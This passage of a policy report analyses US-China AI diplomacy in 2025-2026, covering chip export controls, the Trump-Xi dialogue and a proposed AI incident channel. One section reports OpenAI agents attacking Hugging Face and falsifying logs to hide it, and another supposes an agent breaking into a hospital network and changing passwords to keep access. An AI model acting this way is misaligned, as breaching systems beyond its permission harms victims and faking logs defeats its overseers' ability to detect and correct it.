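|---|---|---|
| American chips sold under licence | The application, naming the buyer and the quantity | The buyer can move them after delivery |
| Smuggled American chips | The manufacturer's sales to the first buyer | Nobody outside the smuggling chain knows where they went |
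| Chinese chips | Factory records, if Beijing opens them | Foreigners cannot easily check the records |
| American chips rented abroad | The data centre's customer records | The operator may not know what the customer is training |

A licensed sale of American chips leaves a better record than smuggling or a Chinese company's purchase of Huawei chips. The advantage over Huawei purchases helps inspectors only if American chips replace Chinese ones, which is unlikely while Chinese demand exceeds supply.

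The Institute for Security and Technology judged in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that Washington would find the H200 licence conditions difficult to audit and enforce once the chips were in China. Location checks would help, and the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would require companies to verify that their chips stay in authorised places. Treaty inspectors could use the same technology, or Nvidia's tracking software, if Beijing accepted it.

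How much damage a missing chip does depends on the agreement. BIS had approved nearly 880,000 chips for China by May 2026. If China had received them all and inspectors had lost track of 1 percent, the missing 8,800 H200s could together perform about 8.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than two days at full speed, or about four days at a more realistic third of that speed.

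A looser agreement might limit only the largest runs, those of 10²⁷ operations or more. The same hidden chips would then need more than three years at full speed to reach that limit. Advocates of a near-total halt therefore have much more reason to fear chip sales than advocates of a slower pace, who could tolerate some missing chips.

The choice also depends on how much chip sales would raise the chance that China signs an agreement. Suppose that if Washington withholds chips, China has a 10 percent chance of signing and inspectors have an 80 percent chance of making the agreement work, so the chance of a working agreement is 8 percent. If selling chips cut the inspectors' chance to 40 percent, sales would have to double China's chance of signing, to 20 percent, to break even. In practice they would have to raise it further, because China would keep the chips if no agreement followed. These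 numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

The diplomatic record gives a little evidence on one of them. China agreed to the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons while American chip controls were at their tightest so far, and the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026 with most controls still in place, so denying chips has not prevented small agreements. A halt would be a much larger demand, because it would require Beijing to stop training better models while it was behind. Goldstein and Salib are probably right that China would refuse terms that locked in its inferior position.

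Timing also complicates the bargain. Triolo expects pressure from the controls to ease as Chinese factories produce more chips, in which case Washington should trade soon. McGuire, however, expected Nvidia's advantage over Huawei to grow. If he is right, Washington can wait while its offer becomes more valuable.

Washington could reduce the conflict by selling chips only to declared data centres where monitors could check the chips' location and use. Beijing would gain compute, and both governments would gain practice with inspection before they negotiated a limit. The H200 terms fell far short of this because the testing they required took place in the United States. Beijing complained about the H20's security and would probably see tracking devices as a way to spy.

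### Who gains from each position

Several participants in this argument would profit if their side won. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers, and American and Chinese developers compete for the same scarce chips. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race when its chief executive asked for a slower one. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it based its pitch to investors on a market it estimated at $30 trillion. A slowdown that froze companies in their current positions would benefit Anthropic as the leader.

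Anthropic also employs people who made the policy it defends. Tarun Chhabra worked on technology in the Biden White House. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. But the company lost sales when it barred Chinese-controlled firms from its models in September 2025. Amodei also held similar views on the danger of a race before he had a company to protect. Triolo quotes him warning in 2017 that competition between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

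OpenAI used fear of China to ask for government help. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The company's submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. Aschenbrenner, who argued that the free world's survival depended on building more compute, started an investment fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

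Critics of chip controls also have interests, most obviously Nvidia. Triolo is a partner at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, which advises companies on doing business in China and elsewhere, so its clients could benefit from looser controls.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives heavily to work on AI risk, funded RAND and the Georgetown centre where some architects of the export controls had worked. It once gave OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also the main funder of Transformer, which published the article criticising race rhetoric and disclosed the connection in it.

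## 2026: the AI dialogue between Trump and Xi

The Trump administration came to office determined to win the AI race, and in 2026 it began discussing safety measures with China, its main competitor. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. According to the American side, they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. These agreements are much weaker than the verified halt that some AI risk advocates want.

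### Why Washington agreed to talk

American officials first presented the talks as protection against criminals and terrorists. Anthropic had built a model called Mythos and withheld it from the public so that hackers could not exploit it. During the Beijing summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would agree on a "protocol" for AI. He stressed the aim of keeping models like Mythos away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Both governments had reason to want this, because a criminal group with such a model could attack banks in either country.

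Over the summer, AI agents attacking without instructions became a further danger. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that after the September summit, Bessent listed uncontrollable agents among the possible subjects for the talks, along with cyber and biological weapons. The incident channel dates from the same summit. Mythos probably helped start the dialogue, and the agents' attacks gave it a practical task, though the main evidence for both is timing.

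Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Trump had "more leeway" to approve the discussions because he was confident the United States was ahead. During détente, by contrast, American leaders accepted ceilings on missiles when the Soviet Union had caught up. If Chan is right, Washington could become less willing to talk as its lead shrinks.

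### Beijing, 13–15 May

Relations were tense when Trump arrived in Beijing. Washington had recently sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI. Beijing had blocked Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders.

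The leaders discussed AI anyway, but the White House left it out of its list of results. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists deals for 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year of farm purchases, along with two new bodies to manage trade and investment. The following week, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence", confirming what Bessent had told CNBC.

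Trump and Xi were restarting a dialogue on AI that American and Chinese officials had begun in Geneva two years earlier. The officials had spent part of the Geneva talks arguing over export controls. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that the new talks would go better if the governments discussed chips in separate meetings.

### Washington, 23–25 September

Xi's visit to Washington gave the dialogue a name and added the incident channel. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and separately listed the "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's foreign ministry included both measures in an eight-point account of the visit, but called the first the China-US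 AI Dialogue.

The two governments disagreed about what to call the technology. Trump thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake and prefers "super intelligence" (SI). The White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use his term, and Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Chinese ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. Under that definition, the attack on Hugging Face would not count as an SI incident, because existing models carried it out. American officials clearly mean AI in general, but a written procedure would have to define the term.

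China's account also gave the talks a broader purpose. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The quoted parts of the American text promise only an exchange of views.

Neither side explained how the channel would operate. The American announcement set no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each government would share, according to InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the presidents also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries.

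### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent described the dialogue to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York as a way to protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange is close to Sheehan's idea of safety in parallel. Bessent also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, and spoke of reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership".

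Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told reporters that both men thought it would be good to have at least minimal safety measures. When a reporter asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* (iDNES.cz).

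Bessent described the most specific result a day later, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

| Meeting | American account of the AI results | Chinese account |
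|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Nothing in the fact sheet, but Bessent announced a "protocol" | An intergovernmental dialogue |
| Washington, September | A Super Intelligence Dialogue and an incident channel | An AI Dialogue and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions, announced by Bessent on television | Joint work to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control |

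The difference is largest for Shenzhen. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese ministry's account says Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control and Trump called for cooperation, but it describes no specific mechanism. Human control of AI in general is a broader aim than human involvement in military decisions, and it commits the Chinese military to less. The 2024 Lima sentence covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments published it.

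Bessent's wording also leaves the scope unclear. A rule about "any" military decision would cover even missile defence, which would need an exemption. He also said, more narrowly, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. In the earlier example of two navies' drones in a disputed strait, the first shot would probably not count as a major operation, so the narrower rule would allow a drone to fire it without human involvement.

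"Involved" is also a weak word, because it would include an officer who approves everything out of automation bias. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, raised the same danger in the VOA report. He wanted governments to work out concrete scenarios in which AI errors could start or prolong a war, to help decide where a human must step in.

Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen. In the text printed by Sputnik's *Trump, Putin, Xi Discussed International Situation, Strategic Stability* (2026), the three countries plan talks on reducing nuclear risks but do not mention AI or human control over nuclear weapons.

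### The November round and the next deadlines

It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place. The Korea Times took the American promise of an exchange "by November" to mean the presidents' meeting, in which case it happened on 19 November. But Cyprus Mail's *Trump-Xi meeting just kicked can down the road* (2026) described separate talks planned for late November. The accounts of Shenzhen describe a conversation between the leaders. A session of technical officials would have needed to discuss the definitions that Trump said the leaders had skipped.

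The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reports that, according to sources, Washington had hollowed out the summit's agenda and saw it as a setting for that meeting. This suits talks between the two governments but does nothing for other countries that might suffer an AI incident.

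The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. Bessent called the two-month extension from November a "compliance period" to test whether Beijing would buy the farm goods it had promised. Mary Lovely of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said Beijing would have preferred a longer extension, but Washington wanted a "short leash" because it was worried about deliveries of rare-earth magnets (Newsbeast, *«Κοντό λουρί» από την Ουάσιγκτον στο Πεκίνο για το εμπόριο*, 2026).

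The AI talks do not formally depend on the truce. But Beijing suspended military dialogues for fifteen months after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, so it could suspend an AI channel over tariffs.

### How an incident channel would have to work

The channel depends first on domestic law, because a government can only pass on what it knows. Paul Triolo told VOA that both countries would need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The deadline for reporting matters as much as the duty to report. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger, but a government under attack would not wait 15 days for an explanation.

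Companies may also be slow to find out that their own agents caused an incident. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A reporting duty would therefore need to come with a duty to monitor agents and keep records that the agents cannot alter.

The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they report it to each other. In 1971 Washington and Moscow agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Such events are rare and easy to recognise, but unwanted behaviour by AI agents is common. If the threshold is too low, important warnings will get lost among trivial ones, and if it is too high, a government may not hear of a problem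 until it has caused damage.

Experts disagree about where to set the threshold. Triolo thought an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country was a likely trigger. Chan expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson of Brookings added that both countries' leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command systems. The governments could combine these ideas by having technical staff handle intrusions that did no damage, informing senior officials as well when there was serious harm, and leaving anything that affected nuclear forces to the leaders.

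The channel also needs someone to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo suggested that technical staff at existing AI safety institutes or new regulators run the channel. They could exchange routine notices every week, so that both sides would be used to the channel before a crisis and would notice if the other stopped replying. But a safety institute may not know what its own country's intelligence services are doing, so staff would need a way to check before telling the other government that an intrusion was an accident.

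### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose an American company is testing an agent that finds weaknesses in computer systems. A configuration error leaves the agent connected to the open internet, and it breaks into a Shanghai hospital's network. It changes some passwords to keep its access, and doctors can no longer open patient records.

The hospital tells the Chinese authorities within hours, and their investigators trace the traffic to an American cloud service. They cannot tell whether it is espionage, sabotage or an accident. If the company notices the problem, it shuts the agent down and informs the American government. Officials there confirm that no American agency was involved, and their technical staff send a notice to Beijing. The Chinese staff reply with what the hospital has seen, and the two teams work out whether the agent has left anything behind.

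The notice would need to be detailed enough for Beijing to check, but some of the most useful details are sensitive.

| Information | Why China would want it | Why Washington might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Times of access and internet addresses | To confirm the source and block it | Little reason to |
| The security hole the agent used | To protect other hospitals | American intelligence agencies may use the same hole |
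| The agent's instructions | To rule out espionage | They may reveal a customer or a secret project |
| How the agent got past its controls | To judge whether it could happen again | The explanation may help others do the same |

China would also have secrets to protect. If the hospital also treated soldiers, Beijing might not want to tell Washington which records the agent had accessed. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the two governments protected this kind of information.

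Beijing would also have to decide whether to believe the notice, because a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could call the attack an accident. Suppose Chinese investigators at first think an accident and an attack are equally likely. The table shows how a notice, or the lack of one, should change their view.

| Accidents that Washington reports | Attacks it passes off as accidents | Chance of an accident after a notice | Chance of an accident without a notice |
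|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 30% | 20% | 60% | 47% |
| 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |

In the first row, Washington would send a notice after 80 of 100 accidents and 20 of 100 attacks, so 80 of every 100 notices would be true. The percentages are invented, but they show that poor reporting by companies weakens a notice almost as much as frequent lying by the government does. They also show that once Beijing expects Washington to report most accidents, it would take silence as a sign of an attack. If a company did not notice its agent's activity for a week, as in the Hugging Face case, a working channel could make Beijing more suspicious than no channel would.

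The reverse case is harder. If a criminal in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model to hack a hospital in Ohio, the developer would have no logs, and Beijing could truthfully say it knew nothing. The most capable American models mostly run on their developers' own servers, so Washington could report more accidents than Beijing, which American officials may come to see as unfair.

### How much more the relationship can bear

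Most experts who discussed the talks expected little beyond this. McGuire said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to accept limits. He still thought the talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Chan considered a grand bargain or an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

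Bessent saw no conflict between dialogue and rivalry. He called the race and the military understanding "two very different" matters and said of the race, "We must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He also claimed that AI attacks came from Chinese models and that frontier American laboratories were the best defence. His claim about Chinese models is wrong, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were built with American models, and it leaves out the accidents that the incident channel is supposed to deal with.

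The separation is also less clear than Bessent suggested. Liao noted that the Chinese military wants AI to act faster than its adversaries. A rule that makes commanders wait for a human would therefore reduce the advantage both militaries are seeking. Five days after the Washington summit, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

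The talks do not amount to accommodation, because Washington made no concessions to Beijing in return for them. In September it refused to negotiate over its chip controls, and it tightened them three days before the Shenzhen meeting. It did agree to describe the relationship as one of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", after leaving out "respect" in May, but it gave up nothing by doing so.

The policy is closest to managed competition, though most of what Rudd's framework requires is missing. The only red line, from Shenzhen, is a remark in a television interview that does not appear in the Chinese accounts. Beijing has not accepted chip controls as fair competition and has promised countermeasures against the new rule. Bessent expects cooperation on testing models, but it has not yet happened. He is the nearest American equivalent to Rudd's daily manager, but he also handles tariffs,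 sanctions and farm purchases.

The two governments can build an institution quickly when they want to, as they did with the Board of Trade. They chartered it in May, began operating it in September and held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They also agreed to the AI dialogue in May, but in November Bessent was still describing its incident channel as something they were going to set up. Trade is easier because officials can count soybeans and aircraft without revealing secrets.

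## 2021–2026: how Beijing answered managed competition and guardrails

In October 2021 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met China's most senior diplomat, Yang Jiechi, in Zurich. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* linked the talks to an earlier call in which Biden and Xi had discussed how to "responsibly manage the competition" between their countries. Yang told Sullivan that China opposed defining the relationship as "competitive", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Yang Jiechi Meets with U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2021). Rejecting that definition is a narrower claim than denying that the two countries compete. Chinese officials have since accepted that some competition exists, but they want other words to describe the relationship as a whole.

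### Why Beijing distrusted the American words

Dong Chunling gave three reasons for Yang's objection in *How Relations Can Move Forward* (2021). Dong works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which has ties to China's Ministry of State Security.

- The word "competition" casts the two countries as rivals, and other governments may come to see world politics in the same way.
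- It draws both countries away from their own development. Each would watch the other's every move, count the other's gains as its own losses, and risk falling into a prisoner's dilemma.
- During Trump's first term, American officials pursued policies meant to suppress China in the name of competition, so the word was no longer neutral. If Biden kept it, Democrats and Republicans would try to outdo each other in toughness.

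The third reason is the strongest, since Chivvis also found that toughness on China was one of the few things the two parties agreed on. The second is less convincing because Beijing was also competing for the lead. A 2017 Chinese government plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

Foreign Minister Qin Gang also attacked the word "guardrails" a month after the United States shot down the Chinese balloon. In *Foreign Minister Qin Gang Meets the Press*, Qin (2023) said that American "competition" meant containing China in every respect, and he compared the United States to a runner who tries to trip the athlete in the next lane. He said Washington's call for "guardrails" really meant that China should not respond in words or action when attacked. He added that no guardrail could prevent a derailment if the United States did not brake.

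Qin's complaint has some merit when a guardrail restricts retaliation but not the action that provoked it. For example, Beijing might suspend military talks in response to tighter American chip controls. An agreement to keep talks open whatever happens would rule out that response but leave Washington free to tighten the controls. Campbell and Sullivan's 2019 essay gave Chinese readers another reason for suspicion, because its goal was coexistence on terms that favoured American interests.

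The complaint applies less to rules that bind both countries equally, such as human control over nuclear launches. Open military channels also protect Chinese forces, which the complaint leaves out.

### Respect, coexistence and the four red lines

According to the German Marshall Fund's *The U.S.-China Leaders Meeting on November 16*, the Biden administration said it would be competitive with China when it should be, collaborative when it could be and adversarial when it must be. Xi offered Biden three principles of his own at their video meeting in November 2021.

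The first was "mutual respect". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) said this covered each country's social system, its core interests and its right to development. Washington would therefore have to stop pressing for political change in China, defer to Beijing over Taiwan and give up trade restrictions meant to hold China back.

The second principle, "peaceful coexistence", would require less, only that both countries rule out conflict and confrontation. American officials had already spoken of coexistence, and Xi proposed adding the word "peaceful", according to the USC U.S.-China Institute. That made it a Chinese formula, since Beijing has paired peaceful coexistence with non-interference in other countries' internal affairs since the 1950s. The third principle, "win-win cooperation", rests on the claim that both countries gain from working together and lose from confrontation.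 Washington could hardly accept it fully while treating better Chinese AI as a loss for the United States.

When Xi met Biden in Lima in November 2024, he spelled out "mutual respect" as four red lines, which the Chinese Foreign Ministry calls "the most important guardrails and safety nets" for the relationship. The table gives an interpretation of what each would mean in practice.

| Red line | What Washington would have to do | American policy that may cross it |
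|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Oppose Taiwanese independence outright and support peaceful reunification | Arms sales to Taiwan |
| Democracy and human rights | Stop penalising China for how it treats its citizens | The 2019 blacklisting of surveillance companies over abuses in Xinjiang |
| China's path and system | Accept Communist Party rule as legitimate | Promoting democratic AI as an alternative to China's, as Drexel proposes |
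| The right to development | Stop using trade and technology to hold China back | Chip controls |

Chinese officials had adopted the American word "guardrails" and changed its meaning. Americans usually mean a procedure that keeps a dispute from becoming a war, whoever is right, while Xi's guardrails would settle the disputes themselves on China's terms. Qin had used the word the same way in 2023, when he called the three joint communiqués that Washington and Beijing issued between 1972 and 1982 the "genuine guardrails" over Taiwan.

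Xi listed the red lines two months before Trump returned to office, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking China's "Four Red Lines" and Its Warning to Trump* interpreted them as an attempt to set the terms for his second presidency. Beijing has not enforced all four equally. It seems willing to bargain over the right to development, but it has suspended talks over Taiwan. In July 2024 it halted nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan, much as it had cancelled military dialogues after Pelosi's visit. It has answered chip controls mainly by restricting minerals. The Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new rule on overseas data centres in November 2026, but Xi still met Trump three days after its release.

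Even on Taiwan, Washington has conceded little in its wording. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States "does not support" Taiwanese independence, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Biden had said the same in Lima, where Xi asked him to oppose independence "unequivocally".

### "Constructive strategic stability"

At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Xi announced that he and Trump had agreed on a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" to guide relations for "the next three years and beyond", which covers the rest of Trump's term. According to Beijing Review (2026), Xi said this meant that cooperation would make up most of the relationship, competition would stay moderate, the two countries would keep their differences under control, and both could expect lasting peace.

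Competition is now part of Beijing's official description of the relationship, although it comes after cooperation. This change began before 2026. China's account of the Lima meeting lists "responsibly managing competitive aspects of the relationship" among the principles both presidents accepted, but in the same account Xi said that competition between major countries "should not be the underlying logic of the times".

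Joe Mazur of Trivium China, a consultancy in Beijing, thought the new phrase showed a wish for "more institutional guardrails" around both competition and cooperation, according to CommBank's *Xi promotes 'strategically stable' ties after Trump summit* (2026). CommBank also likens the phrase to the "constructive strategic partnership" that the two governments spoke of building in 1997. Fudan University's Center for American Studies expected the new phrase to "dilute the narrative of competition".

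If Washington accepted Xi's definition in full, it would have to treat rivalry as the smaller part of the relationship and keep it within limits that nobody has set. Without agreed limits, an American official can call chip controls ordinary competition and a Chinese official can call them a breach. "Strategic stability" also has an older meaning in arms control, that neither nuclear power would gain by striking first. If Beijing held Washington to that meaning, the phrase would commit the United States not to seek the ability to disarm China. Such a commitment would come close to rough parity, but the White House has not said that it accepts one.

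The White House adopted the label and tied it to "fairness and reciprocity". Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, saw "a mutually useful ambiguity" in the two accounts, because Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. The two governments agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the new relationship, which could define the limits or leave them ambiguous.

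### Chinese scholars on AI

Chinese scholars who write about AI are often less concerned with official labels. Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, argues against the idea of a race but says that the two countries need not abandon competition. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks that a race rewards speed, makes it politically sensitive to share information and leads officials to read even defensive measures as hostile. An AI system that malfunctions could then look like an attack. Xiao wants to separate the management of shared risks from the contest over capabilities, and to begin with small steps:

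- experts from the two countries would compare ways of evaluating AI safety;
- they would agree on what they mean by terms such as "risk";
- the two governments would run joint or parallel exercises in which a system fails and one side misreads the failure;
- they would explore ways to communicate about incidents whose cause is uncertain.

In a parallel exercise, the two governments could each rehearse the same scenario at home and then compare results, so neither would have to show the other its systems.

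Liu Chong, also of CICIR, prefers shared terms for risks and graded levels of response over fixed red lines. If a government announces a red line and its rival appears to cross it, the government has to retaliate or look weak, often before it knows what happened. Graded levels would let it start with a technical query and escalate only if the harm proved serious. The approach suits AI incidents because their seriousness may become clear only after several days. It would offer less protection against a deliberate attacker, who could keep each action just below the level that would trigger a serious response.

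In *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), three research assistants at a Fudan University centre on AI governance read the May summit more suspiciously. They noted that Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that he wanted to put American values into AI practices and "roll those out to the world". In their view, the proposed guardrails were partly a bid to write the rules while Washington was ahead. Qin made the same objection less calmly in 2023, and Bessent's words support it. Their claim that Washington had acknowledged China as a peer able to stand "on equal footing" is less convincing, because Bessent also called China "substantially behind us".

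Chinese scholars also disagree about whether chips belong in the AI dialogue. Xiao would keep shared risks separate from the competition over capabilities, and Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, wanted chips discussed in separate meetings. The Fudan researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the dialogue. If officials in Beijing agree with them, every new American chip control will weaken the safety talks.

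### Slowing down, and the United Nations

Asked about Amodei's September 2026 call for slower AI development, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that the ministry also wanted countries to develop AI in an "open and inclusive" way.

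News outlets described the ministry's reply as a rejection of a slowdown, but in the passages they quoted, the ministry attacked the motives behind the call and did not mention pace. Amodei had also asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, so the ministry was answering a proposal under which China would slow down while behind. The reply is good evidence that Beijing rejects those terms, but weaker evidence of how it would respond to a slowdown that bound both countries equally, which neither government has offered.

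Beijing would rather have the United Nations lead on AI. After the Washington summit, Guo called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" and said the UN should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China has a veto in the Security Council, and developing countries, many of which it courts, hold most of the votes in the General Assembly. Washington would have less control over the rules there than in bilateral talks or a club of allies. The two approaches can still coexist, since each country co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI in 2024. But China's support for the UN has limits, since it has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization outside the UN system.

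### What the programmes would require of Beijing

Mutual guardrails depend most on incident reporting. Beijing has agreed to an incident channel, and Chinese law is moving towards the oversight the channel would need. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that officials had been working on a general AI law since 2023, and that a 2024 Communist Party resolution proposed a system for overseeing AI security. In February 2025, Chinese experts launched an AI safety association as a counterpart to the safety institutes of other countries, whose international network had excluded Chinese institutions.

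The 2023 balloon incident is a discouraging precedent for accident notices about AI agents. Beijing said the balloon had drifted off course by accident but gave Washington little evidence it could check. Foreign Minister Qin Gang then complained that the Americans had acted "with a presumption of guilt". Washington would be just as likely to disbelieve a notice about an AI agent unless Beijing sent technical details with it.

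**Keeping military channels open.** Managed competition requires Beijing to keep talking to Washington even when it is angriest. According to China's account of the Biden–Xi meeting in Lima, the two governments restarted or set up more than 20 channels of communication under Biden, so Beijing does value them. But it treats Taiwan as a reason to close some of them.

Rudd's framework would require Beijing to limit cyber intrusions, and American developers want Chinese companies to stop distilling their models. In Lima, Xi said there was no evidence for claims of "cyberattacks from China". In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. The ministry is unlikely to forbid a practice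 it considers normal, although regulators could start with China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require lawful sources of training data.

Beijing made a similar promise in 2015, when Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The security firm FireEye recorded a fall in Chinese intrusions, but found that it had begun in 2014, the year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement. A denial therefore need not prevent a deal, though it makes the deal harder to enforce.

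A verified halt would require foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres, and stable parity would require each country to be able to see what the other was building. Beijing has offered neither. The Fudan researchers say the American rule sending H200 chips through the United States for testing raised fears of tampering and hidden access, and that accepting it could mean recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain. Because these are objections to one-sided checks, Beijing might find mutual inspection easier to reconcile with its demand for equal treatment, but Washington would then have to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

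Of the proposals for the United States to give up part of the contest, parity comes closest to Beijing's own language. Xi said in Lima that neither country should deprive the other of its right to development to stay ahead, though his words would still allow China to take the lead by outdoing the United States. On spheres of influence, Xi opposed forcing other countries to take sides, which rules out an exclusive American bloc but does not commit China to leave American partners alone. Beijing has limited purchases of American chips, even though looser chip controls would seem to require the least of it. Domestic suppliers already made more than 41 percent of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025, according to the Fudan researchers.

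### How far to trust the words

Official statements are a poor guide to what Beijing will do next. Qin dismissed guardrails in March 2023, but in November, after Beijing had removed him as foreign minister in July, Xi agreed to restore military dialogues and start talks on AI.

Translation adds uncertainty. Beijing Review has "moderate competition" where China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has "competition within proper limits", so readers might expect less rivalry from the first version and rules from the second. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. When the head of the Ministry of State Security called in a recent article for a system to manage AI *anquan* risks, he may have meant foreign spies and political unrest as well as models that nobody can control.

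Scholars write more freely than officials, but those at state institutes rarely criticise current policy in public. Dong's essay also appeared on an English-language website aimed partly at American readers. Scholars' proposals show which ideas are acceptable to discuss in China, but do not commit the government to them.

How Beijing acts when it has a reason to stop cooperating would be better evidence of how it views the AI incident channel. In 2024 it suspended arms control talks with Washington over US arms sales to Taiwan. If it kept the channel open after the next large sale, that would suggest it sees the channel as protection for China rather than a favour to Washington.

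## 2025–2026: the politics of accommodation in Washington

An American president can make many of the concessions that accommodation requires without asking Congress. Congress can then forbid them by law, expose how officials made them, or refuse to approve anything more lasting. By early December 2026, House leaders of both parties wanted the annual defence bill to restrict chip sales to China. The Democrats had just won both chambers and were promising to investigate the sales officials had already approved.

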